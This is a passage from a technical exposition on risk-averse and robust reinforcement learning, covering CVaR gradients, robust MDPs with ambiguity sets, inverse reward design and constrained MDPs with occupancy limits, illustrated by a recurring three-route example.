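The most direct way to train for CVaR is a policy gradient, a rule that adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the objective. Greenberg and colleagues, in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), take the standard version as their starting point. The agent runs N episodes, finds the α-quantile v of their returns, discards every episode above v, and updates the policy with

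(1/(αN)) Σᵢ (Gᵢ − v) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The first sum runs over the remaining episodes and the second over the steps of each one. The term ∇ log π is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The rule follows from the threshold formula because, at the best threshold, a small change in b has no effect, so only the policy's influence on the shortfall remains. Since Gᵢ − v is never positive, each update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, in proportion to how far Gᵢ falls below v.

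This wastes most of the data. At α = 0.05 the agent learns from one episode in twenty, and at α = 0.01 from one in a hundred. Small batches can also make risky policies look safe. With 20 trial runs of Route A and α = 0.1, the estimate is the average of the two lowest returns. It is 10 if no run includes a fall (36% probability), −10 if one does (38%), and −30 if two or more do (26%). In the first case, Route A looks like the best of the three routes. The estimates average about −8, which is too optimistic by 2.

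The other problem is harder to fix by collecting more data. Suppose an agent is learning to reach a goal, with a return of 10 for success and 0 for failure, and it currently succeeds in 5% of episodes. At α = 0.1 the worst tenth of episodes all return 0, so v is 0, every Gᵢ − v in that tenth is 0, and the update is zero. If the success rate rose to 50%, the CVaR would still be 0. The CVaR starts to rise only when the agent succeeds more than 90% of the time, and until then the gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that under certain conditions it traps the agent at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

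They propose a two-part remedy called CeSoR, short for cross-entropy soft risk. The "soft risk" part starts training with a level near 1, so that successful episodes count, then gradually lowers it to the intended α. On its own, this would make the agent less cautious for much of its training. The second part compensates by changing which episodes the agent trains on. The designer names some conditions that the simulator can vary, and a cross-entropy method makes the ones behind low returns more common. It does this by repeatedly shifting a probability distribution towards the samples of interest. The algorithm then reweights the episodes to correct for this change in frequency. The agent practises mostly under bad conditions but still learns from the episodes in which it copes with them. If half of all sampled episodes came from the worst 5%, a batch of 1,000 would contain 500 of them instead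 of 50.

Greenberg and colleagues tested CeSoR on maze navigation, driving and computing resource allocation, at α levels of 0.05 and 0.01. It achieved better CVaR than the standard gradient, including on tasks where the standard gradient failed completely. CeSoR's sampling requires a simulator with adjustable conditions, and it can make a hazard more common only if one of those conditions produces that hazard.

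### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning avoids the waste in a different way. It estimates the whole distribution of returns that follow each state and action, usually as a list of quantiles, whereas ordinary methods estimate only the average. The agent learns each quantile by weighting errors unequally. For the 5% quantile, an outcome below the current estimate pulls it down with weight 0.95, and an outcome above pulls it up with weight 0.05. The pulls balance when 5% of outcomes lie below the estimate. Every episode contributes to the estimates, and averaging the lowest quantiles gives the CVaR.

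Moghimi and Ku, in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* (2026), use such estimates to optimise any spectral measure of the whole return. Their algorithm alternates between two steps, which for CVaR are:

1. Read the current value-at-risk v from the estimated distribution at the start of an episode, and score each return as h(G) = v − (1/α)(v − G)⁺.
2. Hold v fixed and train the policy to maximise the average of h(G).

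For Route A at α = 0.1, a return of 10 scores 10 and a fall scores −390. Their probability-weighted average is −10, which is the CVaR. The policy must also keep track of the reward collected so far, because h applies to the total. Solving both steps exactly never makes the objective worse, but the process may stop at a policy that is not the best.

Using all the data does not by itself remove blindness to success, because h is flat above v. In the goal example, every episode would score 0, whether or not it succeeded. Moghimi and Ku cite this blindness as a reason to prefer broader spectral measures, and most of their experiments use the mixture of average and CVaR.

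One of their experiments uses a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent chooses the doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days, and the drugs vary in effectiveness. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. With α = 0.1 and ω = 0.4, their version of TD3 reached an average of 100 and a CVaR of 54, compared with 72 and 45 for plain TD3. A competing method that applies the risk measure at each step reached an average of 88 and a CVaR of 31. The 9-point gain in CVaR over plain TD3 is less than twice its standard error over five training runs, so it may be partly luck. The gain in the average is clearer, but it may come from learning a whole distribution rather than from caution. Plain TD3 estimates only averages, and learning a distribution can improve a policy under any objective.

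A second experiment trained investment policies using only recordings of an agent that had learned to maximise returns. The policies divided money among an American share index, gold and cash, using prices from 2005 to 2024, with the last fifth of the period held back for testing. The table shows scores in the test period for α = 0.2, with the standard deviation across training runs.

| Weight ω on the average | Average | CVaR |
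|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99 ± 1 | 1 ± 2 |
| 0.8 | 98 ± 2 | 4 ± 5 |
| 0.6 | 96 ± 6 | 6 ± 9 |
| 0.4 | 94 ± 6 | 12 ± 16 |
| 0.2 | 85 ± 9 | 31 ± 16 |
| 0 (CVaR only) | 87 ± 17 | 33 ± 41 |
| Equal split, no learning | 89 | 41 |

More weight on CVaR improves the worst outcomes and lowers the average, as intended. But pure CVaR gives very erratic results. In the training period it reached a CVaR of only 23, against 29 for the mixture with ω = 0.2, although it optimized only CVaR. This gap is small compared with the variation between runs, which was twice as large for pure CVaR. A small weight on the average seems to steady training with little loss of caution.

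Splitting the portfolio equally among the three assets gave a better CVaR than every learned policy, and a better average than the two most cautious ones. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to the recordings, which came from aggressive trading and contained little diversification. If a method requires the agent to stay close to the data, a cautious objective cannot recover safe behaviour missing from that data.

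Ni and Lai study how errors in the reward affect CVaR. Their agent never receives numerical rewards. After each episode a person compares it with a fixed reference episode, and an adversary may reverse up to C of the K answers. They bound the regret, the total CVaR lost over K episodes relative to the best policy, when the transition probabilities are known. Up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the bound is

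(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ measures how clearly the answers reflect differences in reward. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and the second by 10. The reason is that CVaR multiplies the weight of a bad episode by up to 1/α, so a wrong label on such an episode does up to 1/α times as much harm as it would to an average.

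To limit the damage, their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in areas where it has little information about the reward. This lowered regret under all four simulated attacks. The formula is an upper limit, so actual losses may grow more slowly as α falls. But the formula and the simpler count of discarded episodes both imply that keeping the same regret per episode at a tenth of the α takes about ten times as many episodes.

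### Choosing α

The axioms hold for every α above 0 and up to 1, so they give no basis for choosing one value over another. Levels of 5% and 1% are conventions from finance. Greenberg and colleagues use both, while Moghimi and Ku use 0.2 for trading and 0.1 for HIV treatment, where they consider the outcomes more random and the stakes higher.

A designer can at least compare α with the frequency of the failures that matter. On Route A, where falls happen 5% of the time, the CVaR is −30 at α = 0.05, −10 at 0.1, 2 at 0.25 and 6 at 0.5. If α is far above the failure rate, the average includes so many ordinary episodes that the falls barely affect it. Setting α below the failure rate adds no caution on this route, because the worst 5% of episodes are all falls, and it leaves fewer episodes to learn from. The comparison requires a known failure rate, which is hard to estimate when failures are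 rare.

The choice also depends on whether good episodes can make up for bad ones. Over a thousand independent episodes, Route A's return totals about 8,000, with a standard deviation of about 276, while Route C's totals exactly 6,000. If falls are repairable and the owner cares only about the total, taking C gives up about 2,000 for almost no protection. If one fall destroys the only robot, later episodes cannot compensate for it, so a small α makes sense. The owner can also apply CVaR to the thousand-episode total instead of to each episode. At α = 0.1, this would favour the ledge.

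## Preparing for a set of possible environments

At α = 0.1, the CVaR agent takes Route C because the corridor never produced a bad episode in training. Reweighting the training returns could not have accounted for the flood, because none of them came from a flooded corridor. In robust planning, the designer does not know which environment the agent will meet, so they list possible environments and score each policy by its lowest average return across them.

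### The robust Markov decision process

A robust MDP has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor as an ordinary one, but a whole set of transition functions, the ambiguity set 𝒫, replaces the single P. If J(π, P) is the average return of policy π in environment P, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

*Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of preparing for a set of possible environments to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave and to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

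Suppose the designer of the three routes thinks the probability of a fall on the ledge could be anything from 5% to 30%, and that the corridor may flood. Route A's worst case is the crumbled ledge, where it averages −2, and Route C's is the flood, where it returns −14. Neither change affects Route B, which averages 7. The robust agent takes B, even though A averages 8 in the training environment, 1 more than B.

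This objective protects against uncertainty about which environment the agent will face, but not against chance within an environment, because it counts only the average result in each one. If the set contained only the training environment and the flood, the scores would be 8, 7 and −14. The agent would go back to the ledge and fall in one episode out of twenty.

### The robust Bellman equation and rectangularity

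In an ordinary MDP, planning works backwards through the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust version adds a minimum:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′) }

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. Each application of the equation multiplies the error by at most γ, so the values converge from any initial guess, as they do in ordinary planning.

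The equation gives the correct worst case only if the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of the transition probabilities it allows for each state and action. The worst transition can then be found separately for each state and action, without searching over whole environments. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that robust MDPs with general sets lose the properties that make ordinary MDPs tractable, and that rectangularity restores efficient computation.

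The drawback is that the worst case can combine misfortunes that could never occur together. One of Grand-Clément's examples has a start state with two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad state, and the other action has these probabilities reversed. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If the agent knows nothing about p, it can flip a coin between the actions and reach the good state half the time, whatever p is. But a set that is rectangular in states and actions allows p = 0 for one action and p = 1 for the other, even though the designer knows that p is the same for both. Both actions then lead to the bad state, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero.

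A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, allows the environment to vary independently across states but keeps the link between actions within a state. In this example it restores the value of the coin flip. It still ignores links between states, which is why robust policies have a reputation for timidity. Suppose a route passes ten doors, at most one of which is locked, and a locked door reduces the return by 5. The true worst case is a loss of 5, but a rectangular set allows all ten doors to be locked, for a loss of 50. The agent would therefore accept a detour that loses 40, even though the route can never lose more than 5.

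Dropping rectangularity entirely makes planning harder, partly because the agent may then need a memory. If p in Grand-Clément's example is known to be either 0 or 1, a single try reveals which, and the best policy uses this information on every later visit. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this. Gu and colleagues use a compromise called d-rectangularity, which describes every transition as a blend of d basic distributions. Each of these distributions can change, but the transitions from a single state cannot change separately. States with similar features therefore change together, as they would if ice made every road slippery.

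### Measuring the distance from the training environment

Designers rarely list environments one by one. They usually take the training transitions p₀ and include every distribution within some distance δ of them. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ p₀) = Σₛ′ p(s′) log [ p(s′) / p₀(s′) ] ≤ δ

With this choice, the search over all distributions in the set reduces to a search over one number β:

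min over p of Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′) = max over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log E₀[exp(−βV(s′))] − δ/β }

where E₀ is the average under the training transitions. The right-hand side is the entropic value-at-risk of the next state's value at level α = exp(−δ). CVaR also corresponds to a worst case over a particular set.

The KL divergence compares probabilities outcome by outcome, and it is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p₀. A KL set therefore excludes any distribution in which an outcome that was impossible in training can occur, however large δ is.

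*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) surveys an alternative, the Wasserstein distance. It measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The designer chooses the distance between any two states. The Wasserstein distance stays finite even when the distributions do not overlap, so a set of distributions defined by it can include outcomes that never occurred in training.

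The table shows how much this matters for the three routes. Each route is a single draw of its outcome, and each ambiguity set is sized so that the probability of a fall on the ledge can reach 30%. The Wasserstein set includes the flooded corridor as a possible outcome, and any two different outcomes are a distance of 1 apart.

| Ambiguity set | A (ledge) | B | C (corridor) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
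| Listed changes: falls up to 30%, flood | −2 | 7 | −14 | B |
| KL, δ = 0.32 | −2 | 3.2 | 6 | C |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.25 | −2 | 4.5 | 1 | B |

The KL agent takes the corridor, C, which is the only route that a flood ruins. C always returned 6 in training, so no distribution in the KL set gives it any other return. B loses value under both distances because both allow distributions in which its coin is biased, though the designer has no reason to doubt the coin's odds.

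The Wasserstein set leads to a better choice only because someone included the flood among the possible outcomes and gave it a sensible distance from the others. If the distance between two outcomes were simply the difference in their returns, the worst case in the set would lower every route's average return by the same amount. The agent would then rank the routes as a risk-neutral agent does and take the ledge. Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified distance among the modelling choices that can make these methods fail.

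### A deep method

Most robust algorithms work on tables of states and actions. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends KL sets to continuous control with neural networks. It adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards the agent for some randomness in its actions, and trains it on a fixed collection of recorded steps from the training environment. The worst-case formula is hard to apply in this setting because it requires a separate search for β at every state and action, and an average over next states, while the recordings usually contain only one next state for each action.

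Cui and colleagues train one network to output a good β for any state and action, and a generative model to produce additional plausible next states. In their tests, using the shared network took less than 2% of the training time of searching for each β separately, and was about as robust. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the full method trained in 36 minutes, compared with 16 for SAC and 238 for RFQI, an earlier robust method.

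The tests changed the simulator after training. When engine power on LunarLander changed by 20%, DR-SAC averaged a return of 240, while every other method fell below 180. When power dropped by 30%, DR-SAC's return was 9.8 times that of SAC. On HalfCheetah, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 while one joint's damping varied by up to 50%, and SAC fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%. The ratio of 9.8 makes the advantage look larger because a ratio grows very large when the weaker method scores close to zero.

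All these changes alter the strength of effects the agent already knew. The method prepares for a worse mixture of the next states produced by a generative model, which learns from training data. The experiments therefore support KL sets for weaker engines and stiffer joints but provide no evidence about new hazards. Cui and colleagues also assume that the rewards stay the same, so their set would leave out the flood if the state recorded only the agent's position.

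### Replacing the edge of the set with a penalty

An ambiguity set has a sharp edge. An environment just inside it counts fully, and one just outside doesn't count at all. Gu and colleagues also study a softer version, in which nature may choose any transition but pays for its distance from the training transition:

min over p of { Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′) + σ D(p, p₀) }

The distance here is total variation, the share of probability that has to move. Nature then shifts probability wherever doing so lowers the return by more than σ per unit moved. On Route A, turning a safe crossing into a fall lowers the return by 40. With σ above 40, nature changes nothing and A keeps its score of 8. With σ = 30, nature turns every crossing into a fall, and A scores −30 + 30 × 0.95 = −1.5. The penalty removes the set's hard boundary, but the designer still has to choose σ, and A's score is very sensitive to that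 choice.

### A probability for each environment

A designer who knows roughly how likely the environments are can replace the worst case with a tail measure. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, did this for simulated robots. The designer gives a probability distribution over physical parameters such as body mass, ground friction and joint damping. Training then repeats these steps:

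1. Draw N sets of parameters from the distribution, and run one episode with each.
2. Keep only the worst α share of the N episodes, as the CVaR policy gradient does.
3. Update the policy on these episodes with an ordinary policy gradient method.

The policy does not observe the parameters that distinguish one robot from another, so it has to work without that information. Small values of α made early learning unstable, so Rajeswaran and colleagues kept all episodes for the first few iterations. This was a simpler forerunner of the approach in CeSoR, which lowers α gradually.

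In a further stage, the robust policy runs in the target environment to collect data. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of parameters that explain the observed movements well, and training resumes with the updated distribution. The initial robust policy therefore has to be safe enough to run in the target environment before training is finished.

The best-known test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Rajeswaran and colleagues used the standard algorithm TRPO to train three policies, each on a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9). None of them worked across the whole range of test masses, and even slight differences could make the robot fall over. They also trained an EPOpt policy with α = 0.1 on masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, so about 95% of the probability lay between 3 and 9. This policy succeeded at almost every mass tested and lost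 almost nothing in performance. The result dates from 2016 and concerns one parameter in a simulator, so it mainly shows that a policy can become brittle when it trains on a single model. The comparison policies neither varied the mass nor discarded good episodes, so the test does not show how much each change helped. Rajeswaran and colleagues also report robustness to effects that did not vary in training, but the objective does not guarantee this.

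In the three-route example, suppose the corridor is flooded in one environment out of ten and the ledge is always sound. When the episodes from all environments are pooled, the worst tenth average −10 on Route A, where half of them are falls, and 2 on Route B. On Route C, the worst tenth are exactly the flooded episodes, which average −14. So the agent takes Route B, as it did with the hard set.

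The formal objective in *EPOpt* differs from the algorithm in whether bad luck within an environment counts as risk. The objective averages it out by taking the mean return within each environment before averaging over the worst α share of environments, whereas the algorithm counts it because it sorts single episodes. In this example, the routes score 8, 7 and −14 under the objective, which therefore favours the ledge, while the algorithm favours B.

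### Separate measures for chance and ignorance

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) lets the designer choose one risk measure for chance within each environment (the inner measure) and another for ignorance about which environment is the true one (the outer measure). In the paper's example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution exactly. The inner measure is this average under a given distribution, and the outer measure averages the result over the less favourable half of the distributions that the policymaker considers possible. Pooling all the distributions would instead give the average of the lowest 5% of incomes across them, which does not describe the poorest 5% of any actual population.

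With one environment in ten flooded, the combinations give three different choices of route:

| Within each environment | Across environments | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 8 | 7 | 4 | A |
| Average | Worst tenth | 8 | 7 | −14 | A |
| Worst tenth | Average | −10 | 2 | 4 | C |
| Worst tenth | Worst tenth | −10 | 2 | −14 | B |

Only an agent that is cautious about both chance and ignorance takes Route B.

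For longer tasks, Han, He and Liu apply both measures at every step. Converted to rewards, their Bellman equation is

V(s) = maxₐ outer over P [ inner over s′ ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ) ]

The agent starts with a prior over transition probabilities and acts for a fixed number of steps. It then updates the prior with what it has observed and samples a set of possible environments from the posterior. For each state and action, it computes the inner measure in every sampled environment and uses the outer measure to combine these values, repeating both steps until the values converge. It then follows the new policy, taking some random actions to keep exploring.

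The two kinds of caution lead to different policies in an inventory task. A shop pays a fixed cost for each order, a storage cost for unsold goods and a penalty for unmet demand. The risk-neutral policy restocks to 8 units when 2 or fewer are left. With CVaR at α = 0.2 as the inner measure, the shop still restocks to 8, but does so when 5 or fewer are left. A robust policy based on a KL set restocks to 7 when 4 or fewer are left. Both kinds of caution make the shop order earlier, but only caution about the demand distribution lowers the level it restocks to.

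In a betting game, the agent trained on coins that landed heads 60% of the time and then faced coins with other probabilities. An outer CVaR performed better than an outer average in the worst of these environments. Policies based on KL and Wasserstein sets had an advantage only when the actual change matched the size of the set. For small changes, the policy that was best in training still performed best, and for large changes, all the methods performed about equally.

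Under this scheme, the agent's extra caution disappears as training data accumulate, even if deployment is as uncertain as before. The convergence theorem shows that the posterior settles on the true transitions of the training environment, which leaves no uncertainty for the outer measure to act on. Han, He and Liu suggest stopping the training early, but then protection against a changed environment depends on how little the agent knows about the old one. The scheme suits an agent that continues to learn in the environment where it works.

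Caution in both layers can also require many more samples. The main term in their bound on the number of samples grows with 1/(α₁α₂)², where α₁ and α₂ are the inner and outer CVaR levels. If both are 0.1, this term is 10,000 times as large as with plain averages. The bound gives a sufficient number of samples, so the actual need may be much smaller.

Their test on market data compared ways of hedging one-year options on two Chinese share indices in 2023–24, with an average as the inner measure. Losses on the two options were 401 and 190 yuan with an outer CVaR, 96 and 99 with an outer average, and 455 and 253 with the standard Black-Scholes method. The outer CVaR did worse than the outer average on both options, but each figure comes from a single year of prices, and a measure designed for bad scenarios may well cost money in a year when they do not occur.

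### Treating the reward as evidence

The reward can also be wrong in a new environment. A designer who tests a robot on grass and dirt will write a reward that works there, but won't have deliberately chosen the values it assigns to other terrain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

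They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let φ be a list of features of a path, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and let w be the weights that the true reward gives to them. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, and records the average features φ̃ of that behaviour. The probability of each candidate w is then

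P(w | written reward, training environment) ∝ exp(η w·φ̃) P(w) / Z(w)

The number η represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so assigning high reward to every possible behaviour does not give a candidate an advantage.

If the training environment contained no lava, the lava feature is zero on every path there. Changing the lava weight then changes neither the exponential nor Z(w), so the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior whatever the written weight on lava is, including zero.

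This uncertainty protects the robot only if it is also risk-averse. Suppose the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 per lava cell equally likely. Their average is 0, so a risk-neutral robot drives straight across. A robot that plans for the worst of these weights counts each cell as −10 and goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as taking the worst case for each state or for each path, or comparing each state with a reference point. A reference point is useful because adding the same amount to the reward of every path doesn't change behaviour, so training evidence cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

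Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with grass, dirt and targets in training and lava added afterwards. In their illustration, the robot that takes its reward literally crosses the lava, while the inverse reward design robot avoids it. In another case, two sensors always agreed in training, but some test cells register as a target on one and as grass on the other. The literal robot goes to these cells because its reward happened to use the first sensor, while the other robot heads for a target on which both sensors agree. The harder versions have no lava feature, so the robot has to detect from raw observations that the ground is unfamiliar.

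Unlike a list of environments or a KL set, the method covers hazards that the designer never thought of. But the robot must be able to perceive the novelty and must plan after seeing the new environment. In the flooded corridor, an agent that senses water would avoid Route C, but not if it records only its position or committed to C during training. The robot also avoids harmless novelties. Gravel is as unfamiliar as lava to a robot trained on grass and dirt, so the worst candidate reward for each is low.

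### Who chooses the set?

Critics object that robust planning doesn't solve the problem, because the designer must specify a set that contains the change without knowing what will change. If the set is too small, the agent remains exposed to changes outside it. For example, if the designer allows for a fall probability of up to 7%, Route A has a worst-case average of 7.2, so the agent stays on the ledge.

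Adding environments to the set can make the policy worse. Suppose the designer adds one in which a rockslide makes Route B return −20. The worst-case averages become −2, −20 and −14, and the agent goes back to the ledge, where it already falls in training, because of an event that may be almost impossible. The worst-case objective does not weight environments by likelihood, so the least plausible one can determine the policy.

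Assigning probabilities addresses this part of the objection. If a rockslide happens in one episode out of a thousand, the worst tenth of Route B's episodes average about 1.8 instead of 2, and the agent still takes B when one environment in ten is flooded. But the designer then has to choose a distribution and a level α, and data on rare changes are scarce. Inverse reward design similarly requires a prior over possible true rewards, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes, and a robot whose candidate rewards never penalise lava would not avoid it.

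A better defence is that every designer has to choose a set of environments. One who trains on a single simulator and maximises the average return has chosen a set with one member. Writing the set down at least lets other people criticise it, which is easiest when it is stated in physical terms. An engineer can judge whether engine power might drop by 30% or a torso might weigh 9 instead of 6, but few could judge whether a KL radius of 0.32 is reasonable without first translating it into a risk of falling. This defence is convincing for quantities people know are uncertain. It is much weaker for a flood that nobody has imagined, since reviewers may overlook it for the same reasons as the designer.

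## Limiting where the agent spends its time

Setting an occupancy limit requires less knowledge than planning against a set of environments, for which a designer has to describe how each one behaves. The designer names a hazard region, a set of states where the agent should spend little or no time, and chooses the largest share of time it may spend there. For the ledge, the designer needs to know that crossings are dangerous, but not how often the agent falls or how bad a fall is.

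Chehade and colleagues give examples in which danger depends on where a system goes. A robot may touch a forbidden region, or a power grid may run repeatedly near its voltage or line-flow limits. If most such episodes end without damage, the danger hardly appears in the returns, though it still appears in the occupancy.

### Planning with occupancies

The occupancy and the rewards together determine the average return, so a planner can treat the shares d(s, a) as unknowns and look for the best ones. Some combinations are impossible, because an agent cannot spend half its time in a room it has no way of entering. Possible shares are never negative and satisfy one equation for each state s:

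Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s. The left side is the share of time the agent spends in s, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting in s or moving there from the previous state. These equations, called the flow constraints, are linear in the shares, and so is the average return. Finding the best occupancy is therefore a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

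Zhang, Bedi and colleagues prove in *Beyond Cumulative Returns via Reinforcement Learning over State-Action Occupancy Measures* that every solution d of the flow constraints is the occupancy of an actual policy. As before, the policy's action probabilities π(a | s) come from dividing d(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s. Multiplying the flow constraint for s by π(a | s) expresses d(s, a) as a starting term plus γ times the inflow from the previous step. Substituting this equation into itself repeatedly shows that d(s, a) is the sum of the discounted probabilities of being in s and taking a at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is the definition of occupancy.

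Suppose an agent starts in a yard and at each step either stays or enters a shed that it can never leave, with γ = 0.9. If it enters at once, the shares of discounted time are 0.1 for the yard and 0.9 for the shed. If the designer limits the shed's share to 0.45 and the agent uses the whole allowance, the flow constraints give 0.5 for staying in the yard and 0.05 for entering the shed. The policy therefore enters with probability 0.05/0.55, or about 9% per step. Halving the shed's share requires cutting the probability of entering by much more than half, and the linear programme calculates the required probability automatically.

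### Constrained Markov decision processes

A linear programme that limits time in the hazard region is a special case of the constrained MDP, which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A constrained MDP has one or more costs in addition to the reward, and the agent maximises its average return while keeping the average total of each cost below a limit. If the cost is 1 for each step in the hazard region and 0 elsewhere, its discounted total is the hazard share divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.05 on the share is the same as a limit of 5 on the total.

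In the three-route example, suppose the designer limits the share of time on the ledge to 0.05. On route A, 0.2 of the steps are on the ledge, so an agent that takes A with probability q spends 0.2q of its time there, and q can be at most 0.25. The best policy takes A in a quarter of episodes and B in the rest, for an average return of 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.25, compared with 7 for always taking B.

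A single limit already makes randomising worthwhile here, although Kushwaha and colleagues explain random policies as a way to satisfy several limits exactly. For J limits, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies is enough. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives a linear programme that computes such mixtures directly.

Learning algorithms usually replace the limit with a price. With τ as the limit and H as the hazard region, the Lagrangian is

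L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ (τ − d(H))

where λ is the price per unit of hazard share. For a fixed price, the agent faces an ordinary task with a lower reward in the hazard region. Altman shows that, under suitable conditions, the best price leads to the same optimal value as the original limit. In the example the best price is 5. It charges Route A 0.2 × 5 = 1, which cancels A's advantage over B. The price also measures what the limit costs, since relaxing it from 0.05 to 0.06 would raise the average return by 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, to 7.30.

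The usual way to find the penalty is to raise it when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise, in proportion to the gap. Below a penalty of 5 the agent always takes A, which exceeds the limit by 0.15, and above 5 it always takes B, which stays below the limit by 0.05. The penalty therefore rises three times as fast as it falls, and the agent chooses A in about one training round out of four. The average over all rounds is the correct mixture, but the policy in any single round is always A or always B, so looking only at the final policy can mislead a designer.

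### Caution penalties

Zhang, Bedi and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a more general penalty, which they call caution. The agent maximises

J(π) − c ρ(d)

where ρ is any function of the occupancy and c is its weight. The flow constraints stay the same. If ρ is convex, the problem has no false optima, so a method that keeps improving the occupancy in small steps cannot get stuck below the best value. Convex means that the penalty for a blend of two occupancies is never higher than the same blend of their penalties.

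| Caution term | ρ(d) | Convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Log barrier on a hazard region H | −log(τ − d(H)) | yes |
| Peak exposure over regions H₁, …, Hₘ | the largest of d(H₁), …, d(Hₘ) | yes |
| Per-step variance | Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)² − (Σ d(s, a) r(s, a))² | no |

Divergence from a demonstrated occupancy, a form of expert matching, is also on their list.

**The log barrier** is a penalty that grows without bound as the hazard share approaches τ. With τ = 0.05 in the example, the agent maximises 7 + q + c log(0.05 − 0.2q), and the best q is 0.25 − c. At c = 0.05 it takes the ledge in 20% of episodes, and at c = 0.25 or more it never does. Any positive c keeps the agent within the limit, because the penalty is infinite there. The size of c determines only how far inside the limit the agent stays. Zhang and colleagues write of a similar barrier, on the returns of several tasks, that the agent meets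 every requirement if c is large enough, but any positive c is sufficient there too.

The formula differs between papers because S̄ can mean either the safe set or the danger set. Zhang and colleagues use it for the safe set and write the barrier as −log(d(S̄) − (1 − δ)). Chehade and colleagues use it for the danger set and write −log(τ − d(S̄)). The shares of time spent in the two sets add up to 1, so the two expressions are equal when δ = τ. But a reader who puts a danger set into the first formula, with δ = 0.05, would require the agent to spend more than 95% of its time in danger.

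The **peak exposure** term penalizes only the time spent in the region the agent occupies most. Suppose Route B is closed and the designer has named both the ledge and the corridor as hazards. For c below 10, the agent always takes the ledge. Above 10, it takes the ledge in two thirds of episodes and the corridor in one third, which gives each region a share of 0.133. The largest share falls from 0.2 to 0.133, but the total time in danger rises from 0.2 to 0.267. Peak exposure therefore suits harms that build up separately in each place, such as wear on a stretch of track. Total exposure is the better quantity to limit when the agent might be destroyed in any region.

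**Per-step variance**, the reward volatility from the discussion of variance penalties, is not convex because blending policies can create variance. If one policy earns 0 at every step and another earns 1, neither has any variance, but an equal blend has a variance of 0.25. With this penalty, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but a method that only tries small changes can stop at an inferior deterministic policy.

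Zhang and colleagues get around this by introducing a second distribution, penalizing its distance from the occupancy, and improving the two in turn. The method is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes no longer help. In their conference paper, they also propose a convex substitute, the average squared distance between rewards drawn from a fixed reference distribution and the policy's average reward. Multiplying out the square shows that this equals a constant plus the squared gap between the policy's average reward and the reference's. The substitute therefore no longer measures the spread of the policy's own rewards, and a policy whose rewards vary widely incurs no extra penalty as long as its average matches the reference's.

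### A primal-dual algorithm and its gridworld tests

The linear programme needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. Zhang and colleagues instead learn the occupancy from samples, together with a number v(s) for each state that acts as a price on breaking its flow constraint. Without a caution term, the best v(s) is the ordinary value of the state. The algorithm repeats four steps:

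1. Draw a state and an action, mostly in proportion to the current estimate of the occupancy, and simulate one step from there.
2. Compute r + γv(s′) − v(s), which shows how much better the step was than the prices predicted, and subtract the charge for caution.
3. Multiply the estimated occupancy by an exponential of the result, so that better choices gain time, and rescale the estimates to the correct total.
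4. Adjust v to reduce the violations of the flow constraints.

The output is the average occupancy over all rounds, and dividing it up by action gives the policy. The number of samples sufficient for an error of ε is proportional to

|S||A| log(|S||A|) (1 + 2cσ)² / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

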